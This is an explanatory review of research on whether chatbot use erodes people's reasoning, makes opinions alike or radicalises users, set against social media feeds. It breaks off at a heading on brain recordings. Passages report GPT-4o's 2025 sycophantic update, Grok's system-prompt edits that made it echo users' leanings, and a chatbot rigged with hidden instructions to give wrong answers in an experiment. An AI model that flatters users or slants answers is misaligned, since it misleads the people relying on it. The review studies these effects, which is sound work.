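# Does relying on AI weaken reasoning, narrow opinion or radicalise people? The evidence, and how it compares with social media

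## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation and runs on a large language model, a system that generates text by predicting the next word. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. People use them to look things up, to draft text and, increasingly, to do their reasoning for them, such as weighing an argument, interpreting a news story or deciding who was right in a quarrel. Critics fear that this habit will weaken people's thinking, make their opinions more alike and draw some of them into extreme beliefs. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss of people's ability to think for themselves is among the three AI fears cited most often in the public record of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Similar fears arose earlier about social media, and researchers have tested them for about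 two decades.

### Five separate claims

These worries about AI contain at least five claims, though in public debate people tend to treat them as one. Evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to another.

One claim is that people accept a chatbot's answers without checking them. The harmful form is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer when the user could have noticed the error. Missing an error that only a specialist would catch does not count.

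Whether people's own reasoning declines is a separate question from whether they over-rely on AI. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an outside aid instead of doing it oneself, as people did with shopping lists and calculators long before AI. Offloading does not by itself show harm. The claim of decline is about unaided performance, meaning how well people do a task once they no longer have the AI. A user may accept a wrong answer from a chatbot and still reason as well as before. A user whose chatbot never made mistakes would have no occasion for overreliance, but might still get out of practice.

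Another claim, that AI answers are slanted and persuasive, combines two claims that need separate proof. Slant is a consistent lean in an AI's answers towards one political side or viewpoint, and researchers can look for it without human participants. Persuasion is a change in what people believe, which slanted answers may not cause, even though accurate answers may persuade many people.

The claim that views grow alike concerns homogenisation, a fall in the variety of what a group of people write, argue or believe. Nobody can observe it in one person. With AI help, every pupil's essay in a class might improve while the essays become more alike. Homogenisation does not imply moderation, since a group can converge on an extreme position as well as a mild one.

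Finally, relying on AI may radicalise some users. This claim is usually about a small number of people, so a finding about the typical user neither proves nor refutes it.

### How a chatbot comes to give its answer

A chatbot's answer depends on the text it was trained on, further training on examples and preferences, and the instructions in effect when the user asks a question. Each of these can introduce slant or sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the merits.

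A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early predictions are close to random. After each one, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the large set of numbers that determine its output. Over millions of sentences, "right", "around" and "back" become the likely continuations. Because several words remain plausible, the model picks among them with some randomness, so the same question can yield different answers.

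*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that the usual training text over-represents dominant languages, cultures and ideologies, and that prediction makes the imbalance worse because it favours common continuations over rare ones. A model can therefore acquire a slant that nobody at the company intended. Companies also make deliberate choices about the text. OpenAI, for example, filters out material such as hate speech and spam before training starts.

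A model with only this training continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers next train it on many examples of requests with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then train it on human preferences, a method that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied to the language model GPT-3. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), people rank alternative answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot's model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers skip the second model and adjust the chatbot directly from the rankings.

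*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if human raters prefer answers that agree with them, the scoring model can learn to reward agreement, and training against its scores can amplify agreement with false premises. Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for the new version. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company judged that such ratings can favour agreeable replies and that, together with other changes, they had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

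Preference training probably doesn't fully explain sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, but before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. This shifts some of the blame from raters' tastes to the developer's choice of training data. Larger commercial models may differ, and outsiders usually cannot inspect their intermediate stages.

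Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement with a user as a fault only where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. In three collections of human ratings, they found only a weak overall preference for the more agreeable answer, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

Finally, the company operating a model can give it written instructions, called the system prompt, before a conversation starts. Editing these instructions changes the model's answers at once, without new training. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok appeared to shift to the right after its maker, xAI, rewrote the system prompt to tell it to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased. System prompts can also introduce sycophancy. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which Grok's own X account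 blamed several lines of its instructions for offensive replies that same week. These included one to reflect the tone and context of a user's post and one to keep the reply engaging. According to the statement, the lines led Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already shown.

Some AI companies publish how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, outside developers and users, in that order, and the higher-ranked instruction prevails when they conflict. Models should be objective by default, and a user can override this only by asking explicitly. OpenAI also undertakes not to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity, and to optimise answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully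 meet these aims.

The information a chatbot stores about a user also affects its answers. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question may therefore get different answers, and a test on a new account may miss what a long-standing user sees.

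### How a feed algorithm orders posts

A feed algorithm is the software that chooses and orders the posts a social media user sees. It mostly selects from what other people have written, whereas a chatbot composes its own text. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes how Facebook selects and orders posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages. The system gathers the available posts and cuts them to about 500, using signals such as the user's past interactions with whoever posted them. It then predicts how the user will respond to each post and sorts the posts by score. The predictions cover engagement, which means actions such as clicking, commenting or watching, and the chance that the user will scroll past.

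X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so its scoring rule is easier to illustrate. The software multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the reply weight to 5.0. The table scores two invented posts with each reply weight. It keeps the repost and like weights at their 2023 values and leaves out the formula's other actions.

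| Post | Chance of reply | Chance of repost | Chance of like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 1% | 4% | 20% | 0.275 | 0.19 |
| Jibe at a politician | 2% | 1% | 4% | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The jibe ranks first with the higher reply weight, and the photograph ranks first with the lower one. The user's predicted behaviour is the same in both cases. The only difference is how much the company values a reply, which may be a furious one.

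*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version of X's published code, which starts from about 1,700 candidate posts. It found 13 places where the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings that X did not release. It also found that X had built Grok into the moderation, labelling and ranking of posts, so chatbots and feeds already overlap.

### Extremity, polarisation and radicalisation

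Attitude extremity is how far one person's view on one issue lies from the midpoint of the scale used to measure it. Someone who wants to abolish inheritance tax outright has an extreme attitude on that issue, but that attitude need not be dangerous or even unusual.

Ideological polarisation is growing distance between groups in their views on issues. Attitudes can become more extreme without it. If supporters of both parties move one step in the same direction, the distance between them does not change. Affective polarisation is growing dislike between supporters of opposing parties, whatever their views on issues, so a study that measures only policy opinions cannot detect it. For example, supporters of two parties may agree more about taxes than they did ten years ago but be less willing to see their children marry a supporter of the other party.

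Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold extremist beliefs, and sometimes to support or commit violence. A single survey answer at the end of a scale does not establish that this has happened, and most people with strong opinions never go through it.

### How large is an effect?

Researchers often report the size of a difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out individual scores are. If one class averages 62 on a reasoning test and another averages 60, and the standard deviation is 10 in both, then d is 2 divided by 10, or 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the two classes overlap almost entirely, with about 58% of the better class beating the other class's average, compared with 50% if the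 classes were equal.

For outcomes that either happen or do not, percentage points are clearer. If the share of people who accept a wrong answer rises from 40% to 50%, it has risen by 10 percentage points. It has also risen by 25%, because 10 is a quarter of 40, and headlines may use this larger figure. The choice matters most for rare events. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 is a doubling, but also an increase of 0.01 percentage points.

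### Narrowing and radicalising at the same time

A small calculation shows why evidence of homogenisation is not evidence against radicalisation, or vice versa, although the two sound like opposites and people sometimes cite evidence of one against the other.

Suppose 100 people's opinions are scored from −4 to 4, with 25 people each at −2, −1, 1 and 2. Their average distance from zero is 1.5. They all start to consult a chatbot, and 99 of them move a quarter of the way towards zero, so a person at 2 goes to 1.5 and a person at −1 goes to −0.75. The last person, who started at 2, goes to 4. The 99 distances now add up to 111. Adding the last person's 4 gives 115, so the average distance falls from 1.5 to 1.15.

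The population has become more moderate on every group measure, although one person is now twice as far from the centre as anyone was at the start. Average extremity has fallen by about 0.7 in Cohen's d, which is more than a medium effect. The gap between the two sides' average views has shrunk from 3 to 2.3, so ideological polarisation is lower, and opinions are closer together.

An average cannot settle a claim about the tail, the few people at the far end of a distribution, and one alarming case cannot show how everyone else is affected. Experiments can also easily miss rare effects. If a chatbot pushed one user in 10,000 to an extreme, an experiment with 1,000 participants would have about a 90% chance of including no such person, while a service with 100 million users would have 10,000 of them.

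### The order of the questions

Asking the questions in this order can save effort, since a bad answer to an early one often makes the later ones pointless.

1. Which of the five claims is at issue, and does it concern the typical user, the variety within a group or a few individuals?
2. What did the chatbot actually tell people, in which version and under which instructions? Without slant, sycophancy or error in the answers, several of the proposed routes to harm fall away, though loss of practice does not.
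3. Did people accept the answers, and could they have noticed what was wrong with them?
4. Did anything change in the people themselves, in their unaided performance or their views, and did the change last?
5. What is the comparison? People without a chatbot would have used a search engine, a friend, a social media feed or their own unaided judgement, and each of these has its own effects.
6. How large is the difference, and could a few people have moved in the opposite direction from the average?
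7. If one person became extreme, what did the chatbot contribute beyond the beliefs, troubles and company that the person already had?
8. Which remedy acts on the step where the harm arises? Removing slant will not restore a lost skill, and practice without AI will not make a chatbot less sycophantic.

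## Testing whether people check what an AI tells them

Psychologists were studying automation bias long before chatbots existed. It is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct. The bias can cause errors of omission, such as missing a dangerous combination of drugs because the pharmacy's software raised no alarm. It can also cause errors of commission, such as following a satnav down a closed road. Overreliance on a chatbot mostly leads to errors of commission, because the user acts on a wrong answer.

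Researchers cannot easily tell whether someone has checked a correct answer from an AI, because people who accept it give the same response whether or not they checked. Checking makes a visible difference only when the AI is wrong, since people who check may reject its answer instead of repeating it. Researchers therefore set problems with known solutions and let participants consult an AI, without telling them that it gives wrong answers to some of the problems, chosen at random. They also need to compare the results with those of people working alone, who make many mistakes too.

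### Seven puzzles and a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments of this kind in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Their pooled analysis covers 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, each of which is one person's attempt at one puzzle. They adapted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Puzzles like this suit a test of overreliance because people could catch the wrong answer with a few seconds of arithmetic.

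In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject. Participants could ignore it, which Shaw considers essential, arguing in an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) that showing people a hypothetical AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether and how to consult a real assistant.

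People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Shaw and Nave summarise this as a gain of about 25 percentage points and a loss of about 15.

The paper also reports a large effect size, a Cohen's h of 0.81. Cohen's h is a counterpart of Cohen's d for comparing two percentages. This one compares how often people were right when the chatbot was right with how often they were right when it was wrong, so it measures how closely their results followed the chatbot's. The harm is the difference between people with a wrong chatbot and people with none, for which h is only about 0.3.

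People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for people without it. A small part of that difference was justified, because the chatbot group got about 51% of its puzzles right overall, roughly 5 points more than the unaided group. But people who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

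### What the 80% refers to

Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the wrong-answer trials, and when they did, they followed the chatbot 79.8% of the time. They therefore followed it on about 42% of all wrong-answer trials. On most of the others, they never saw the wrong answer. The study's most quoted result is that people accepted wrong answers about 80% of the time, but some commentaries, including *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem* (Romero, 2026), omit that this figure covers only trials in which the participant opened the chat. The pooled figure for all three experiments, 73.2%, is also limited to such trials.

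Even 42% overstates the chatbot's effect, because the planted wrong answer was one that people are drawn to anyway. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents, asked the chatbot and got 10 cents again counts as having followed it. Comparing accuracy with that of people working alone avoids this problem. Across all wrong-answer trials, accuracy was 14.3 points lower with the chatbot. If the whole loss came from trials where people opened the chat, it was about 27 points on those trials (14.3 divided by 0.528). On that assumption, out of 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot, about 80 ended with its answer, but only about 27 ended in an error that the person would otherwise have avoided. The assumption is plausible because, in the later experiments, people who opened the chat once or never scored about as well as people did without a chatbot.

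Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) mistakenly presents the figures of 25 and 15 points as the effect of consulting the AI. They are averages over every trial in which the AI was available, including those in which participants didn't consult it, so the effect of consulting it was larger in both directions.

### Time limits, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, placed at random, for comparison. The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% and lowered accuracy with the chatbot by a similar amount. It did not clearly change how often people followed wrong advice once they had opened the chat (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it). Correct advice more than made up for the lost time. Under the limit, people who used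 the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, with 450 participants, Shaw and Nave paid about half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time after opening the chat, compared with 20% for the others. Their accuracy on puzzles where the AI gave a wrong answer rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Participants received both the money and the feedback or neither, so the experiment cannot show which of the two caused the improvement.

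Payment and feedback reduced but did not eliminate people's acceptance of wrong advice. They also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. Compared with people working unaided, those given wrong advice by a chatbot scored 12 points lower without payment and feedback and 19 points lower with them. The figures are too rough to show that the loss grew, but there is no sign that it shrank.

Participants who expressed more trust in AI opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, while those who did better on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to follow its wrong answers. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience of the chatbot may have affected how much trust they reported.

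### When does deferring to an AI pay?

One could object that people are right to defer to a source that is usually correct. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be the best policy in some settings, and from their results we can work out how accurate the AI must be for that to be true.

Suppose that the AI is right with probability p. Access to it then adds 25 points to people's accuracy on a share p of the questions and takes away 15 points on the remaining share, 1 − p. The average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

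25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15.

This is zero when p is 0.375, so an AI that is right more than 37.5% of the time raises average accuracy, and one that is right less often lowers it. At 50%, the rate in the experiment, the gain is 5 points. At 95% it is 23 points (23.75 gained minus 0.75 lost). For puzzles like these, the reply is largely correct, since a good chatbot is right far more than 37.5% of the time.

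The break-even point is not a constant of human nature, though. The table uses unrounded results and adds the third experiment.

| Participants | Solved alone | Solved with AI right | Solved with AI wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

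The last two rows are based on one unaided puzzle per person, so their break-even points are approximate. The break-even points differ because the AI has to be more accurate to help people who are already good at a task. Someone who copied every answer would be right as often as the AI, so they would break even when the AI was as accurate as they were alone. In all three rows the break-even point is lower than unaided accuracy, because people rejected wrong answers more often than right ones.

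The calculation also holds only if people behave the same way whatever the value of p. If a chatbot is nearly always right, its users may check it less, and then each rare error would lose them more than 15 points. People would soon stop using an obviously bad one, which would limit the damage. The value of p also has to be the AI's accuracy on the questions a person asks, so a model's exam score is a poor substitute if the person mostly asks about local by-laws.

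More important, the sum gives an extra error the same weight as an extra correct answer. If each new error did ten times as much harm as a new correct answer did good, the loss term would be 150(1 − p) and the AI would have to be right about 86% of the time. This matters far more for a nurse looking up a dose than for someone looking up a film. The sum also leaves out any later loss of unaided performance, which needs a different kind of test.

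### Do the results need a "System 3"?

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for reasoning that happens outside the brain, in an AI, and describe it as automated, driven by data and responsive to the person using it. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of their own thinking. They reserve "cognitive offloading" for when people delegate a step but still judge the result, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Nave's example of offloading, quoted by Wharton Executive Education, is using a calculator, which does the sum while the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

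The experiments did not directly observe the difference between surrender and offloading. When participants consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, the researchers counted it as surrender if they accepted that answer, and as offloading if they rejected it and then solved the puzzle. But a participant may think hard, arrive at 10 cents and then see the chatbot give the same answer. The researchers would count this as surrender, even though the participant had deliberated and made the mistake on their own.

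Automation bias and ordinary trust in a source that has usually been right both already predict the central finding, that people's accuracy rises and falls with the machine's. Shaw and Nave respond that automation bias concerns particular errors, while surrender is a broader habit of depending on the AI. They also argue that feedback helps distinguish surrender from a rule of thumb such as "the AI is probably right", because learning about the AI's mistakes should weaken the rule. People did rely on the AI less when they received feedback and payment, but some reliance remained. The rule of thumb could explain that too, because seven puzzles give people few chances to learn how unreliable a source is.

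A more informative experiment would have people write down an answer before they see the chatbot's, then record whether they abandon their own. Until such results exist, "System 3" is best read as a name for an outside source of reasoning, because the current data can be explained without adding a third system to the theory of the mind.

### Saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people decline to answer when they are unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) focused on this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about films and let people leave any unanswered.

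The researchers chose the questions to make the AI fail. Each was about a small visual detail, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few people write about such details online, so a model trained mainly on text tends to invent an answer. They used a fairly weak model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on Monica's vehicle but were often right on the other questions. The study therefore measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often chatbots give it.

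In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In the other experiments, unpaid participants without AI declined between 17% and 36% of the time, and with AI the rate was never above 6%. Results were similar whether people had to request the advice or saw it automatically, as they do with AI summaries in search results. Among the unpaid participants in three of the experiments combined, correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Average confidence, measured in only one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) combines these results as if they came from a single group of people.

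Relying on a chatbot can be sensible even when its advice is wrong, depending on what the person could have known. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But nobody told the participants that the questions were traps. A person who has never seen the film and believes that chatbots are mostly right has a good reason to repeat the chatbot's answer, and cannot spot the error by thinking harder.

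The fall in correct answers is better evidence of overreliance. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so some people with AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Lenient marking may have exaggerated the fall. The correct vehicle was a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, but "a car" also counted, so people without AI could score with a vague guess. The chatbot named specific wrong car models, such as a Fiat 500, and people who copied them probably lost the mark.

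In three of the experiments, the researchers also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know", so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In the second of these experiments, which reminded people of the rule at every question, payment raised the rate of "I don't know" from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Paid participants also asked for advice less often and, when they had AI, gave more correct answers. Their results still work out to an average loss over six questions of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it.

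### Asking people whether they check

Surveys can get closer to ordinary work than experiments with trick questions. Lee and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, ran the most often cited one. According to Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?*, they asked 319 people in jobs such as computing, design and business about their use of AI at work. The respondents gave 936 examples and assessed their own critical thinking in them. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more.

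The respondents also said they spent less effort on finding information and solving problems, and more on verifying the AI's output and fitting it into their work. Putting less effort into a first draft is not necessarily a loss if the person then reads it properly.

The survey cannot show whether they did. It measured critical thinking by what people remembered and were willing to report, and nobody compared those reports with the quality of the work. People who accept a wrong answer without noticing can't report the error. Skipping the checks on a routine email may be good judgement, and a co-author told Undark that people may review AI output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes. The link with confidence is only a correlation, and people may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought. But it is consistent with Shaw and Nave's behavioural finding that people who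 trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers.

### Planted errors and real ones

The rigged chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the film advice was wrong almost every time. Ordinary users of a good chatbot encounter errors much less often, so we can't infer much from these experiments about the total harm in daily life. But people might accept a larger share of the errors they encounter in daily life, because they tend to check an automated aid less as they come to trust it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

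The planted errors were also unusual. A chatbot's answer of 10 cents matches people's intuition, while many real errors, such as an invented court case, lack that intuitive appeal and are easy to expose with a search. Participants had less opportunity to search than most users do. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere.

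Little was at stake in either study. The largest guaranteed reward for a correct answer was 20 cents, and a mistake had no consequences outside the experiment. The results with payment suggest that people may well check more carefully when their health or job depends on the answer. But people also ask chatbots questions with even less at stake, such as who is right in an argument about a film. The results are a better guide to casual questions like these than to a doctor's or a lawyer's work. The next step for professional work is to plant errors in realistic cases and see whether professionals catch them.

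## Testing whether reasoning without AI gets worse

To find out whether people's own reasoning declines, researchers have to test them without AI. Tests of overreliance cannot show this, and scores on work done with AI mix what the person can do with what the AI can do. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with AI help tended to do worse afterwards without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people).

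In the standard experiment, researchers randomly assign people to work on the same problems with or without AI, then give everyone the same new problems without it. The group that never had AI is essential, because a drop in the other group's scores once the AI is removed may only mean that the AI was helping.

A gap between the groups can still mean either that the AI users lost some ability or that they gained less than the people who kept practising without it. An accountant may forget how to do percentages, for example, while a pupil who copies the answers may never learn. Testing everyone before one group starts using AI helps to show which happened.

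### Ten minutes with an AI, then none

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments of this kind. The researchers recruited 1,222 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

The first experiment used fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For 12 problems, the AI group had a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, beside the question. The researchers had already given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem without penalty. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

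The table gives the results for the last three problems in each experiment, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, comparison group | Cohen's d for solving | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | −0.42 | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.19 | 10% | 7% |
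| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The gap measured in the first experiment is probably exaggerated because of how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, intending to remove those who couldn't do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could solve three problems by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people in the comparison group (25%) and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%), so more weak participants stayed in the AI group.

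A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Because people were assigned to groups at random, about 25% of the AI group, or 48 people, would presumably have failed the same test without help. Only 6 people left the AI group, so about 42 of those 48 stayed. If those 42 solved none of the last three problems and the other 143 solved 73%, like the comparison group, the AI group would average 56% even if AI had no effect. That is almost exactly what the researchers observed. This is an extreme case, since some of the 42 would have solved a problem or two, but it means the 16-point gap is not a safe estimate of AI's effect.

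Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone first tried three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded only people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. The shares excluded were similar in both groups (11.7% with AI and 12.9% without). The researchers also gave the comparison group a sidebar showing solutions that both groups had already seen, and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost something from the screen.

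In the second experiment, the gap in solving shrank to 6 points, or roughly one fewer problem solved for every six people. The gap was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one that large. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant, so this experiment doesn't confirm that people gave up more. It gives the better estimate for fractions, and the effect is small.

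The third experiment tested reading comprehension, using passages from practice material for the SAT, a US university admissions test. Participants answered five questions with or without AI, then everyone answered three without it. On those three, the AI group did worse and skipped more questions, and both differences were statistically significant. But with only 168 participants, the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for d, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from −0.11 (very small) to −0.73 (fairly large).

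### Less able, or less willing?

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so some of the gap in solving may reflect effort rather than ability. In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half the difference in solving. If people could have solved every problem they skipped, giving up would explain about half the gap. It probably explains less, because many would have got some of those problems wrong.

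Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They also suggest that people who rarely struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. A simpler possibility is that participants were irritated. They had just lost a helper without warning and had nothing to gain by trying hard on the last three problems.

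Which explanation is right matters to a school, because irritation would probably pass by the next lesson, while a lasting change in how pupils respond to difficulty would be serious. The experiments can't distinguish the two because they tested people straight after taking the AI away. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews this and similar research, concludes that the results do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

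### Was the harm limited to people who asked for answers?

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported mainly using the chatbot to get answers directly. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the comparison group. Because this breakdown relies on how people reported using the chatbot, it doesn't establish that asking for answers caused the lower scores or that asking for hints is safe.

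But participants chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints, and those who asked for answers may already have been less interested in the task or less confident about harder fractions. All the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, which is somewhat reassuring, but easy problems are a poor measure of how someone will cope with difficult ones.

The 37 people who had the chatbot but never used it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the comparison group, which had no chatbot. Ignoring a chatbot is very unlikely to make someone better at fractions, so these people were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Those who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to randomly assign some people a chatbot that gives only hints.

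### Judging news for a month

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed people for four weeks rather than 15 minutes. They recruited 105 people and analysed the 67 who passed the attention checks and completed all three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4.

In each session, participants judged whether four pictures with headlines were real news or AI-made fakes. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average while people were using it.

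The study became known for a drop in people's accuracy without the chatbot. At the end of the week 4 session, just after using the chatbot, people were 15.3 points less accurate on new items without its help than at the same stage in week 0. MIT News, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, mistakenly describes this as a fall compared with before the study started, but the week 0 score also came after a conversation with the chatbot.

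Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone used the chatbot, is a better guide to lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the data are compatible with a substantial decline or with none. Rani and colleagues think short-term dependency or tiredness may explain part of the steeper fall at the end of the sessions.

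The more basic weakness is that no group judged news for a month without AI. Such a group might have declined too, for example out of boredom. Accuracy fell on fake news but held steady on real news, which counts against simple carelessness, because that should have lowered both. Rani and colleagues suggest that people who had learned to trust the chatbot became less vigilant. That may be right, but only a comparison group could show that the chatbot was responsible.

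The study better supports the more modest conclusion that these conversations did not teach people to spot fakes. Eighteen of the 67 participants began as sceptics and came to believe that the AI was teaching them, but the group as a whole showed no improvement.

### Logic puzzles with help for sale

Missed learning is easier to see in a task that people quickly get better at. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked people to put six objects in order using five logical clues. Participants worked without AI for about eight minutes, then spent 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned groups, then worked without AI again. One group also had no AI for the middle 20 minutes. In the other two, people could ask a simulated AI, which was always right, to reveal the correct position of one object at a time. Participants earned one point for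 each solved puzzle and lost points for each request, 0.1 in one AI group and 0.18 in the other.

The analysis covered 124 people in three groups, all of which improved. On average, people placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute without AI, 1.66 more with expensive help and 1.32 more with cheap help. This is the order one would expect if help replaced practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no AI passed only a lenient statistical test, with a false-positive rate of up to 10%. Final accuracy was nearly identical in all three groups, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

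Wu and colleagues give more prominence to another comparison, in which people who had asked for help did worse afterwards than people who had not (3.42 correct objects a minute against 3.86). Here again, people chose whether to ask for help. Those who found the puzzles hard had more reason to ask for it, and would probably have done worse at the end anyway.

The researchers also found that people who spent a larger share of their time reasoning before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference after accounting for initial ability. AI help could plausibly slow learning by reducing the time people spend reasoning first, but this evidence too depends on what people chose to do. The researchers estimated that almost everyone was better at the puzzles at the end than at the beginning.

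### Brain recordings and "cognitive debt"

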